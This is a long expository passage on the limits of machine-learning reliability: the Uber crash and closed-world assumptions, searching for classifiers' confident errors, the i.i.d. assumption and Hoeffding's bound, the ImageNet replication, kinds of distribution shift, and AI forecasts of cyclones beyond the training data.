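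Unlike the system in the tennis ball example, the one in the crash had a label for unfamiliar objects. "Other" meant that the designers could not say where the object was heading, but the software predicted that it would stay where it was. This is a closed-world assumption about movement, because it treats an object with no listed goal as one that will not move. Her successive positions would have shown something crossing the road at walking pace, even if the system could not tell what she was.

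People at Uber knew that pedestrians cross roads away from crossings. The company trained its operators for this on a closed course with motorised dummies, and operators told the NTSB that they often met such pedestrians during tests. Its cars had covered that route about 50,000 times. So a hazard familiar to the staff was an unknown unknown for the software. Radar engineers had similarly known about lunar echoes before the alarm at Thule.

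The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone, not the software, and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. The operator had looked down towards the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere. In Volvo's simulations, its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

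Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. These changes fix the omissions that the crash exposed, but keeping the history is probably the most valuable because it also helps with objects that nobody has thought of yet.

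### Searching for confident mistakes

A company would rather find such omissions before an accident, but random checks are slow when the important cases are rare. Suppose one web page in a thousand contains hate speech, and a classifier correctly labels about 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. A random sample of 20,000 pages would contain about 20 hateful pages, and the classifier would miss about one of them. A checker would also have to go through about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged.

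Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine* (2011), paid people to find a classifier's mistakes. Workers submitted web addresses that they thought the classifier would get wrong, and earned up to 50 cents for each success, with higher payments when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer. At first workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier labeled hateful, because these were easier to find than hateful pages it labeled harmless. The researchers then created a separate task for each kind of error.

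For hate speech, the classifier misclassified 27% of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 9% of a sample that the researchers had spread evenly over its confidence levels. For adult content, the figures were more than 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that the workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless. The comparison somewhat overstates the workers' success, because they could see the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page, and the percentages leave out the pages they tried and dropped. The confident errors are more impressive than the higher error rates, because the usual sampling mostly found near misses.

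Lakkaraju and colleagues automated part of the search. Their method groups cases that a classifier has labelled confidently, putting together those with similar features and similar confidence. A person then gives the true label for a few cases from each group, and the method selects more cases from groups where mistakes have been found. In a test with a classifier trained on black dogs and cats of other colours, the method selected more cases from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs than from white cats.

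This works only if the mistakes cluster together and the available features can describe the clusters. Otherwise, the researchers acknowledged, no method would beat a blind search. The search can also use its whole budget on one cluster. Bansal and Weld found that the best policy of this type returned nearly identical pictures, mostly of striped cats near a cage, because finding one mistake helps to find others like it. They proposed rewarding a search for how much of the expected input its discoveries help to explain, which produced a more varied set.

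Both methods search a pool of cases already collected, so they can't find kinds of cases that aren't in it. People can search outside the pool, as the workers did on the web. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines the two approaches by deriving simple rules that approximate a classifier's confident answers, then asking people to find cases that contradict them.

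The US defence research agency DARPA took another approach in a programme on open-world novelty that began in 2019. Evaluators changed the rules or contents of games such as Monopoly without warning, and AI agents had to notice and adapt. Unlike a list of known mistakes, this tests how agents respond to surprise. But the evaluators have to invent the surprises, so the tests cover only possibilities that somebody has already imagined.

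### Systems without a list

Language models seem to avoid much of this problem because they learn from vast amounts of text and answer in words. At each step, softmax still spreads 100% of the probability over a fixed vocabulary of word fragments, but the fragments can combine into any description. A system that takes pictures and answers in words can therefore call a twig a twig, or reply that it doesn't recognise the object, which is an advance on a classifier with 54 labels. Such systems should also have fewer unknown unknowns, since their training text mentions jaywalkers, potatoes in tail pipes and radar echoes from the moon.

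However, knowledge has to be applied at the right moment. The failures at Thule and Tempe both happened even though people nearby had the relevant knowledge. A language model that can explain jaywalking might still write driving software that assumes pedestrians use only marked crossings, if nothing in the request points to jaywalking. The model's probabilities would not necessarily indicate the problem, because they measure how likely each token is to come next, and every token in a fluent sentence about an unfamiliar object can have a high probability.

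Designers often limit a language model, which could otherwise answer in free text, to a fixed list of categories. If an insurer uses one to sort claims into eight types, every claim will get one of the eight unless someone adds "none of these" and decides what happens to the claims that land there. Language models also lack information about recent changes. If a traveller asks about a charter flight that started last week, no training text mentions it. The system can look the flight up, but its answer then depends on whether a clerk has entered it in the timetable.

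## The assumption that future cases resemble past ones

The packing shed's October test gave a usable error rate even though nobody had listed what might appear on the conveyor belt. If one apple in a hundred had a fungus that the staff had never heard of, about ten of the 1,000 test pictures would have shown it, and the classifier's mistakes on those ten would have counted toward the error rate. The test relies instead on the i.i.d. assumption, under which whatever appears on the belt will keep appearing in the same proportions.

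The letters stand for "independent and identically distributed", and *Symmetries and Causality* (2026) states the two conditions separately. Cases are identically distributed if they all have the same distribution D. They are independent if the probability of a whole series is the product of the separate probabilities:

P(z₁, z₂, …, zₙ) = D(z₁) × D(z₂) × … × D(zₙ)

Here each z is a picture and its correct label. New lamps would break identical distribution. Photographing every apple five times would break independence, because anyone who has seen one of the five pictures can roughly predict the rest.

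### Where learning theory uses the assumption

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) defines what it means for a program to learn a concept from examples. The examples come from a distribution D, which can be any distribution. In a reasonable number of steps, and with probability at least 1 − 1/h, the learner must find a program that never accepts anything outside the concept and misses at most a fraction 1/h of the concept's examples. D both generates the examples and determines how much each missed example counts.

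Valiant illustrated the idea with an urn that holds S kinds of marbles in unknown proportions. Drawing 2h(S + ln h) marbles, with h = 100, gives a better than 99% chance of seeing kinds that together make up at least 99% of the urn. For ten kinds, that is about 2,900 draws, whatever the proportions. The guarantee no longer applies if somebody swaps the urn afterwards, and even without a swap, up to 1% of the marbles may be of kinds that nobody has seen.

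Valiant accepted this. He wrote that a learner's behaviour on "unnatural inputs" was irrelevant, so nobody needs to describe all possible worlds. That seems reasonable for his example of recognising elephants. But natural inputs can also be missing from a sample. Radar echoes collected while the moon was below the horizon, for example, would not include any from the moon. A kind of case that occurs once in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000, and getting it wrong every time adds only 0.01 percentage points to the error rate. That hardly matters for apples, but rare cases may be the important ones in a warning system.

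The other main version of the theory dates from the late 1960s. In *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, Vapnik (1999) describes a generator that draws cases independently from a "fixed but unknown" distribution, a supervisor that labels them, and a machine that picks the rule with the fewest errors on the labelled cases. This method works for every distribution if and only if the machine's set of rules has a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. For the shed's classifier, which has 1,024 inputs, the dimension is 1,025. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues showed that learning in Valiant's sense depends on the same condition. Researchers call such results "distribution-free" because they hold for any distribution, provided that the labelled cases and the future ones come from the same distribution.

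### How much a held-out test guarantees

The simplest guarantee comes from an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Suppose a classifier is already finished and we test it on n cases. Let Zᵢ be 1 if the classifier gets case i wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let p be the true error rate. The inequality concerns the probability that the measured error rate exceeds p by t or more.

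A positive quantity can reach a given level only so often if its average is low. Applied to exp(s × Σ(Zᵢ − p)), for any s above zero, this gives

P(measured − p ≥ t) ≤ E[exp(s × Σ(Zᵢ − p))] / exp(snt)

where E stands for the average. The exponential of a sum is a product, and for independent cases the average of a product is the product of the averages. Each of these n averages is at most exp(s²/8), because Zᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and has average p. The right-hand side is therefore at most exp(ns²/8 − snt), which is smallest when s = 4t and then equals exp(−2nt²). Errors in the other direction have the same limit, so

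P(|measured − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 test cases, t is 0.0136, so the measured error rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence. With the shed's 1,000 pictures, the margin is 4.3 points. This gives a wider range than the 2% to 4% given earlier, because Hoeffding's bound uses the same margin for every error rate, while the usual formula gives a smaller margin when the error rate is low.

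The derivation uses independence to turn the average of a product into a product of averages. Suppose the 10,000 pictures are five pictures each of 2,000 apples, and the classifier gets either all five pictures of an apple right or all five wrong. Then there are only 2,000 independent cases, and the margin is 3.0 points.

MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states the result without requiring identical distribution. If the test cases come from different distributions, the bound applies to the average of their error rates. The shed needs identical distribution when it takes p to be the error rate on next month's apples. The derivation doesn't involve next month's rate, q, so it would still hold if q were 100%. Testing a million pictures would narrow the margin to 0.14 points, but only for October's error rate.

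The classifier must also be finished before the test. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares choosing among classifiers to choosing an archer for a competition after seeing each candidate take one shot. If enough poor archers try, one of them will probably hit the bullseye. Someone who tests 100 finished classifiers and picks the best can account for such lucky results by multiplying the right-hand side of the bound by 100, which widens the margin for 10,000 cases to 2.0 points. This correction doesn't cover a team that keeps adjusting its classifier after looking at the test results.

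### Whether it is a model of the world

The i.i.d. assumption has the same role as W in the Zave–Jackson formula, since the guarantee depends on it but proving the guarantee does not test it. Smith counted telephone companies' statistical models of telephone use among his examples of modelling, so he would probably have counted this assumption as modelling too. In slides on Vapnik's book, Grupo Inteligencia Computacional, a research group at the University of the Basque Country, similarly writes that the generator "determines the environment" and calls i.i.d. cases the simplest environment.

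However, the assumption concerns only how cases reach the classifier, and describes no object or mechanism. Nothing in it is specific to apples, lamps or lorries, so a hospital could use the same sentence about X-rays.

The assumption still meets the earlier definition of a model of the world, though it contains very little detail. The lack of detail helps with things like the unknown fungus, which the test covers without anyone having to think of it, but it also makes the assumption harder to question. The assumption about radar echoes might have reminded an engineer of the moon, but a manager asked to sign a statement that November's pictures will come from October's distribution would find no hint in it about lamps.

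The assumption that future cases resemble past ones is also harder to refute than the assumption at Thule, which one moonrise showed to be false. A single odd picture is only weak evidence against it. *Lecture notes* (2026), from a course on learning theory, gives the example of toads among pictures of cats and dogs. It treats the toads as draws from a different distribution, and calls the i.i.d. assumption reasonable for a "cleaned and well curated data-set". But a single distribution can also give toads a small probability, and then a picture of a toad is consistent with the assumption. Removing the toads from the data also won't keep them out of the pictures the model receives in use.

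### Hume and the free lunch

In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume argued that nobody can justify the belief that the future will resemble the past. Logic alone can't justify it, because a change in the course of nature is not a contradiction. Past experience can't justify it either, because relying on experience already assumes the belief is true.

*Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026) makes a related argument that Valiant's kind of theory is circular. It argues that nobody can calculate the error the theory bounds without already knowing the true distribution, or therefore calculate the bounds themselves. This goes too far, since the 1.4 points follow from the number of test cases whatever p is. But the paper is right that no finite set of cases can establish the i.i.d. assumption.

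The i.i.d. assumption requires much more than that nature be uniform, and when it fails, Hume's problem is not usually the reason. Somebody can change the lamps, for example, while light and fruit still obey the same laws. People can therefore doubt that October's error rate will hold in November without doubting induction, and they can often find out whether it will by looking at the belt.

The no-free-lunch theorems concern a different difficulty, which is that no learner can do better than chance on unseen cases if every way of labelling them is equally likely. Suppose there are only four possible pictures and a learner has seen the correct labels of three. If the fourth is equally likely to be labelled "bruised" or "sound", every learner has an even chance of getting it right, whatever its method. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that the theorems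 count errors only on cases outside the training set so that a learner gets no credit for repeating what it has seen.

One reply is that the labellings are not equally likely, since the average includes worlds in which one speck of dust turns a sound apple into a bruised one. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the real world is "massively structured" and that a learner can exploit this without knowing in advance what the structure is. The theorems therefore show that a learner needs some assumption about which rules are plausible, not that learning is hopeless. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi add that an algorithm works best when its assumption suits the problem.

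They also don't weaken Hoeffding's bound, which holds for every labelling, including absurd ones. In an absurd world the classifier would also do badly on the held-out test, so the shed's staff would find out before using it. Only the i.i.d. assumption links performance on that test to performance in later use.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

If the assumption holds anywhere, it should hold when researchers collect new cases in the same way as the old ones. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new images this way for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers had competed for almost ten years.

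They took new photographs from Flickr, one of ImageNet's original sources. They followed the original search process and used only pictures uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Paid workers saw grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed, say, a goldfish. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The researchers then chose ten pictures for each class, 10,000 in total, so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original test pictures, and removed wrong labels by hand.

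The classifiers were typically 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new pictures. The best classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance can't explain a drop that large across 10,000 pictures.

Later classifiers lost slightly less accuracy on the new test set than earlier ones did. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. If the losses had come from developers adjusting their classifiers to the original test set over the years, the later classifiers should have lost the most, because they had gone through more of this adjustment.

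The researchers therefore suspected that the new pictures were harder, and made two more test sets from the same pool of candidates:

| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Those with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

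All three sets had correct labels and each would seem well curated, but average accuracy differed by 14 points between them. Recht and colleagues thought this cast doubt on whether learning under the i.i.d. framework can produce reliable classifiers.

The original pictures had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so the matched set should have been no harder, but it was. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching explained most of the discrepancy. Ten workers give only a rough measurement of a picture's selection frequency, and the Flickr pool contained many unclear pictures, some of which scored well by luck. The paper compares this to matching fair coins with rigged ones that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time, the two groups have identical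 records, but the fair coins still have only an even chance of landing heads on the next flip.

When 40 new workers judged each picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the new one. After correcting for this difference, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 (±1.5) of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. Some of the unexplained drop might come from changes in how workers judged pictures, adjustment to the old test set, or some other difference between the two sets. The correction also weakens the finding that better classifiers lost less, because each additional point of accuracy on the old pictures now went with about one additional point on the new ones.

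The correction makes the classifiers look less fragile, because much of the drop came from pictures that people also found less clear. This may not be true of every data set. On the smaller CIFAR-10, which Recht's group also rebuilt, classifiers lost 3 to 15 points, while people did about as well as before. Even with the correction, the i.i.d. assumption fails, because the new pictures came from a different distribution. They differed in the quantity that a careful team had tried to hold constant, and a packing shed is unlikely to do better. The ranking of the classifiers carried over to the new pictures far better than their accuracy did, so a test may still be a good guide to which system to buy even when it is a poor guide to how often that system will fail.

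### Weaker assumptions

Cases are exchangeable if every order of the same cases is equally likely. All i.i.d. cases are exchangeable, but exchangeable cases aren't always i.i.d. For example, a coin toss might decide whether a whole season's apples travel on a smooth road, with an error rate of 3%, or a rough one, with 8.5%. The order of the apples makes no difference, but they aren't independent, since each bruised apple makes it more likely that the road was rough.

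If cases are exchangeable, a new case is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with the past ones. For example, if a program scores 99 past apples and one new one for strangeness, the new one has a 1% chance of scoring highest, ignoring ties. Conformal prediction, a method for attaching error limits to a classifier's answers, relies on this. But exchangeability does not guarantee a single error rate. Before the season starts, the chance of a mistake on the first apple is 5.75%, which is an average over the possible seasons, and no season has that error rate.

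People can also make examples exchangeable by selecting them at random. The shed picked its test pictures at random from the 5,000, so it needed no assumption about apples to compare them with the rest. Random selection can't make November's apples exchangeable with October's, so comparing those does require an assumption.

Other data have an order that matters, such as the successive positions of a robot's arm. A process is stationary if a stretch of any given length has the same distribution whenever it begins. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), which is about fitting a simulator to recorded data, notes that one of its results doesn't need the full i.i.d. assumption. Stationary data are enough if long-run averages settle on the same value in practically every run. However, that result guarantees success only as the amount of data grows without limit, so it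 doesn't provide a margin of error for a finite sample, as Hoeffding's bound does. *Adaptive prediction theory combining offline and online learning* (2025) also drops independence, and instead assumes a limit on how strongly the cases in a single run depend on each other. Stationarity can still fail, for example if a worn joint changes how the arm moves.

Online learning can do without any distribution. Suppose the shed has K classifiers and gives each a weight of 1. For every apple, a program picks one classifier at random, in proportion to the weights, and uses its answer. An inspector then supplies the correct answer, and the program multiplies the weight of every classifier that was wrong by exp(−η), where η is a small positive number. The program's regret is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best single classifier in hindsight. With a suitable η, after T apples

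expected regret ≤ √(T ln K / 2)

For ten classifiers and 10,000 apples, that is 107 mistakes, or about 1.1 percentage points. The proof uses the same limit of exp(s²/8) as Hoeffding's bound. But here the randomness comes from the program's own draws, so the result holds for any order of the apples, even one chosen to cause mistakes by somebody who can't foresee those draws.

In exchange, the shed has no guaranteed limit on the error rate itself. If new lamps make all ten classifiers less accurate and the best of them makes 4,000 mistakes, the bound allows the program up to 4,107. The program also needs the correct answer after every case and improves by making mistakes, which is acceptable for sorting apples but not for launching missiles.

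Theorists have recently studied how little a learner can assume and still drive its average error towards zero. *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) starts from an earlier result that no guarantee can cover every set of possible rules and every process that produces cases. Theorists therefore look for a method that succeeds whenever success is possible. Earlier researchers had found such a method for the case where any rule is allowed.

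*Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2026) restricts the rules instead. If the set of rules lacks a certain infinite branching structure, learning is possible for every process, however its cases depend on each other. But the correct answers must still follow the rules in the set, and the learner has to know the random process that produces the cases. Anyone who knew that process for the shed would already know how often its lamps were likely to change. The theorem also covers only the long-run average and sets no limit on how many apples the program may get wrong first.

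## Kinds of distribution shift and what each holds fixed

When the i.i.d. assumption fails, part of the distribution often stays the same. The rough lorry journey changed how many apples were bruised, but not what a bruise looked like. Researchers classify distribution shifts by which part of the distribution changes and which part they assume stays fixed.

If x is the input and y the correct answer, there are two ways to split the probability of a case:

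p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

The bar means "given". At the packing shed, p(x) is how often each picture turns up, and p(y | x) is the chance that an apple is bruised given its picture. In the other version, p(y) is the share of bruised apples, and p(x | y) is how often each picture turns up among bruised apples or among unbruised ones.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same, by assumption | Example at the shed |
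|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y \| x) | More pictures in dim light |
| Label shift | p(y) | p(x \| y) | A load with more bruises |
| Concept shift | p(y \| x) | Often p(x) | A customer starts counting small marks as bruises |
| Subpopulation shift | The shares of known groups | The distribution within each group | More green apples, fewer red ones |
| Novel support | Inputs appear that had zero probability in training | Nothing that covers the new inputs | Pears |

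The third column lists environment assumptions. They ask less of the world than the i.i.d. assumption does, but somebody still has to check them.

The shed's estimate of how often the classifier is right when it calls an apple bruised depends on whether it assumes covariate shift or label shift. In October the classifier called 86 apples bruised, and 68 of them (79%) were. In a load of 1,000 apples with 500 bruised, it would call about 435 bruised and be right about 425 of them (98%). Assuming covariate shift would mean keeping the 79% figure, which would be wrong for this load. Label shift fits better because the road bruises the apples but doesn't affect how a bruise looks in a photograph.

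Label shift also lets the shed estimate its new error rate without labelling anything. If b is the share of bruised apples, then

share of "bruised" answers = 0.85b + 0.02(1 − b)

If the classifier calls 43.5% of a load bruised, b must be 50%, and the expected error rate is 8.5%. But if the load was ordinary and new lamps made the classifier call 40% of sound apples bruised, the share of "bruised" answers would also be about 43.5%, while the error rate would be 38%. Someone has to check the apples or the lamps to tell these two situations apart, because the share of "bruised" answers is about the same in both.

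### Reweighting the old cases

Under covariate shift, old labelled cases can give an estimate for new conditions. Let p be the training distribution, q the deployment distribution, and L(x) the chance that the classifier is wrong about input x. L(x) is the same in both because p(y | x) has not changed. The expected error rate in use is therefore

Σ q(x) L(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × L(x)

The right-hand side only multiplies and divides by p(x), which rewrites the expression as an average over the training distribution. Weighting each case by w(x) = q(x) / p(x) in this way is called importance weighting.

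Suppose a roadside camera that detects pedestrians makes mistakes on 2% of dry-weather pictures and 20% of rainy ones. The test set has 900 dry pictures and 100 rainy ones, so the error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. The camera is then moved to a town where half the pictures are rainy. To match the new town, each dry picture in the test set gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and each rainy one gets 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The 18 mistakes on dry pictures now count as 10 and the 20 on rainy pictures as 100, which makes 110 in 1,000, or 11%.

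This assumes that rainy pictures in the new town resemble those in the old one. Because the estimate depends mostly on 100 rainy pictures, its margin of error is about 4 percentage points, compared with about 2 for 1,000 fresh pictures from the new town.

Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) uses the same weights for fitting, which gives more influence to the cases likely to matter in use. With plenty of data, this helps only if the program is too simple to represent the true rule. A program that can represent the rule will learn it from either distribution, but one that can't has to make mistakes somewhere, and the weights move those mistakes to cases that will be rare in use.

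### Cases with no weight

Suppose the new town also has fog, which the old town never had. Half of the new town's pictures are dry, 40% are rainy and 10% are foggy. The weight of a foggy picture is 0.1 / 0, which is undefined. Dry pictures contribute 1 percentage point to the error rate and rainy pictures contribute 8. Foggy pictures could add anything from 0 to 10, so from the old pictures we can tell only that the true rate is between 9% and 19%.

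The computer may not report a problem either. It calculates weights only for the pictures it has, none of which are foggy, so it never divides by zero. It adds up the weighted mistakes and returns 9%.

Importance weighting works only if the rule linking inputs to answers stays the same and the training distribution gives nonzero probability to every input that can occur in deployment. The second condition failed at Thule. The designers' description of what the radar would detect did not include the moon, so no reweighting of the echoes they expected could have predicted the alarm.

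Weighting can fail even when the condition is met. If one old picture in 10,000 had been foggy, the weight for foggy pictures would be 1,000, but a test set of 1,000 old pictures would have a 90% chance of containing no foggy ones.

### How much the error can rise

Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained in one setting should do well in another. Their best-known result limits the error of any classifier f from a given set H:

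error in use ≤ error in training conditions + d + λ

The quantity d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the set of inputs on which two classifiers in H disagree, taken over all pairs of classifiers. People can estimate it from unlabelled pictures. The quantity λ is the smallest total error that any one classifier in H makes over the two distributions, so it is small only if a single classifier works well on both.

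To prove the bound, let g be the classifier that defines λ. In use, f can be wrong only where g is wrong or where f and g disagree. They disagree at most d more often in use than in training conditions, and in training conditions they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The error of f in use is therefore at most the error of g in use, plus the errors of f and g in training conditions, plus d.

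For the camera without fog, d is at most 0.4, since the share of dry pictures fell from 90% to 50%. If some classifier could misclassify only 1% of pictures in each town, λ would be 2%. The bound is then 3.8% + 40% + 2% = 45.8%, though the actual error rate is 11%. Nobody can measure λ without labelled pictures from the new town, so in practice it is an assumption about the world.

*Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a version of the limit that does not depend on H. It replaces λ with the average difference between the two labelling rules, which is zero under covariate shift. But it also replaces d with the largest difference in probability over all sets of inputs. For photographs, this difference can be close to 1, so the limit on the error can exceed 100%, which makes it useless.

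### Why no method always adapts

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no method can, in general, do better than the bound by studying unlabelled cases from the new setting.

Their construction can be pictured as a street of 100 houses. A classifier can only pick a point on the street and answer "yes" for lower house numbers and "no" for higher ones. It learns from the 50 odd-numbered houses, which are all "no", and then classifies the even-numbered ones. Covariate shift holds automatically, because no house appears in both groups. The value of d is only 0.02, because any stretch of the street has almost equal numbers of odd and even houses. But if the even houses are all "yes", a classifier that learned "no" from the odd ones gets every even house wrong. In that case, λ is 1, because moving the dividing point to get an even house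 right also gets an odd house wrong.

If the even houses were all "no", the same classifier would make no mistakes. A learner receives the same data in both cases, namely labelled odd houses and unlabelled even ones. Whatever it answers, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

This shows that covariate shift and a small d are not enough without a small λ, and the companion theorem shows that a small λ cannot replace a small d either. A small d and a small λ are enough together, and in the worst case adding covariate shift brings no further benefit. Covariate shift is a popular assumption, but the paper points out that it is also hard to check, because the same input rarely appears in both samples and so almost any labels are consistent with it.

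Reweighting can even increase the error. Suppose the learner trains on all 100 houses, of which numbers 71 to 90 are "no" and the rest "yes", and will then be used only on the last ten. Without weights, the best dividing point is after number 70, which gets only the last ten houses wrong. Reweighting towards those ten makes the learner answer "yes" everywhere, which is right for all of them. But if they have meanwhile changed to "no", which the unlabelled data would not show, the unweighted classifier gets them all right and the reweighted one gets them all wrong.

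The theorems apply to learners with no labelled cases from the new setting. Checking a few even-numbered houses would soon reveal the answer. The theorems also concern the worst case, and natural changes are rarely the worst possible ones for a classifier.

### Shifts that researchers have measured

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects datasets for studying distribution shifts that happen in practice. iWildCam contains photographs of animals from automatic cameras, and its test set comes from cameras in places absent from the training data. Camelyon17 contains tissue samples that may contain tumours, and its test samples come from a hospital absent from the training data. FMoW contains satellite images. Classifiers are tested on images from later years and scored on the region where they do worst.

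In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested on these and other collections whether accuracy under ordinary conditions predicts accuracy after a shift. They trained more than 3,000 classifiers, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and plotted the two accuracies against each other on a stretched scale. The points often lay almost on a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation on the rebuilt ImageNet and 98.4% on FMoW. On iWildCam it accounted for 88% among classifiers previously trained on ImageNet and 54% among the others.

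That is far more regular than the bound would suggest, so classifiers often keep their ranking after a shift, as they did on the rebuilt ImageNet. But the line's position differs from one shift to another, so predicting how far accuracy will fall usually takes labelled cases from the new conditions.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a way around this. Two classifiers agree when they give the same answer, right or wrong, so measuring agreement needs no labels. Where accuracy follows a line closely, agreement between neural networks follows a line with the same slope and position. Agreement doesn't follow a line where accuracy fails to, as on Camelyon17 and, in that paper's tests, iWildCam. People can therefore use unlabelled cases to estimate accuracy and to get some warning of when not to trust the estimate.

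Camelyon17 is an exception. Miller and colleagues found that classifiers with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% on images from a new one. The hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. A test on images from the familiar hospitals could not have shown which of these classifiers would work at the new hospital.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data together with irrelevant features can make classifiers' ordinary accuracy negatively correlated with their accuracy after a shift. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), methods for predicting accuracy after a shift failed on subpopulation shifts where the groups involved a strong spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the answer that holds in training but not elsewhere. They did not fail when the researchers tested one category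 at a time, which removed that link.

Researchers still use WILDS, and it is still hard for models. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), CLIP, a general system trained on captioned pictures, did poorly on iWildCam and FMoW without further training. Fine-tuning on pictures from each collection helped substantially, though one established method improved results less on the shifted pictures than on the familiar ones. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a better result for two of the text collections, which contain online comments and product reviews. The error limits from conformal prediction held on both, although the shifts broke the assumption behind them.

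### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

Weather allows an unusually direct test of novel support, because researchers can remove the strongest storms from the training data and then check whether the model can forecast them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, a model that learns to forecast from decades of past weather, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

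A cyclone is stronger when the pressure at its centre is lower. The researchers removed every training sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics, about a quarter of the data. This removed roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. They then tested the system on 20 Category 5 storms, whose pressure fell below 970. The system's forecasts barely went below 980. When a forecast began with a storm that was already very strong, the system predicted that it would weaken. Nothing in the output indicated that the forecasts were wrong.

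A version trained without a random quarter of the data, but with the strong storms kept, did about as well as one trained on all of it, so having less data did not cause the failure. The usual accuracy scores for global weather were similar for all three versions, so they gave no reason to avoid the one that couldn't forecast a Category 5 storm.

FourCastNet did better when the researchers removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean. It could then forecast many of the strong storms there, apparently by using what it had learned from those in other oceans. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, think something similar happened when AI systems forecast the rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024. About 60 millimetres fell in 12 hours, averaged over the surrounding area, where the maximum in the training data was 33. Two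 systems forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead, while a third stayed below 33. The training data included storms of the same type that had brought as much rain to other places. The researchers found no evidence that the systems could predict the effects of stronger storms by learning only from weaker ones.

Whether a case lies outside the support therefore depends on what the system treats as similar. The Dubai rain was new for its location but not as a type of storm. Similarity in one measurement isn't enough. FourCastNet's reduced training data still included storms with very low pressure outside the tropics, but they didn't help, probably because wind and pressure are related differently in those storms.

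AI has become the best available guide to where cyclones will go. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system trained on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 cyclones. For storms in 2023 and 2024, its five-day position forecasts were off by an average of 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for the leading physics-based system. It also forecast wind strength better than a specialised American hurricane simulation. The meteorologist Michael Lowry reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that, in the 2026 season up to 6 September, the system beat the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days and was about as accurate on strength.

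Alet and colleagues write that these results challenge the view that machine learning does badly on extreme events. That is true if "extreme" means rare. DeepMind trained its system on the strong storms that Sun's group removed from FourCastNet's data, and retrained it for each test year with data up to the end of the year before. Its success is therefore evidence that a learned system can handle rare cases when it has enough examples, but not evidence that it can handle a storm stronger than any on record. Track forecasts are also an easier test of handling extreme storms, because a storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare. Even when trained without the strong storms, FourCastNet forecast tracks about as well as the version trained on the full data.

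The records of past cyclones seem to matter a great deal for forecasting wind strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested a related DeepMind system trained on global weather maps, which are too coarse to show a cyclone's strongest winds. It forecast positions better than the European physics-based system for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but the peak winds it forecast were generally too weak.

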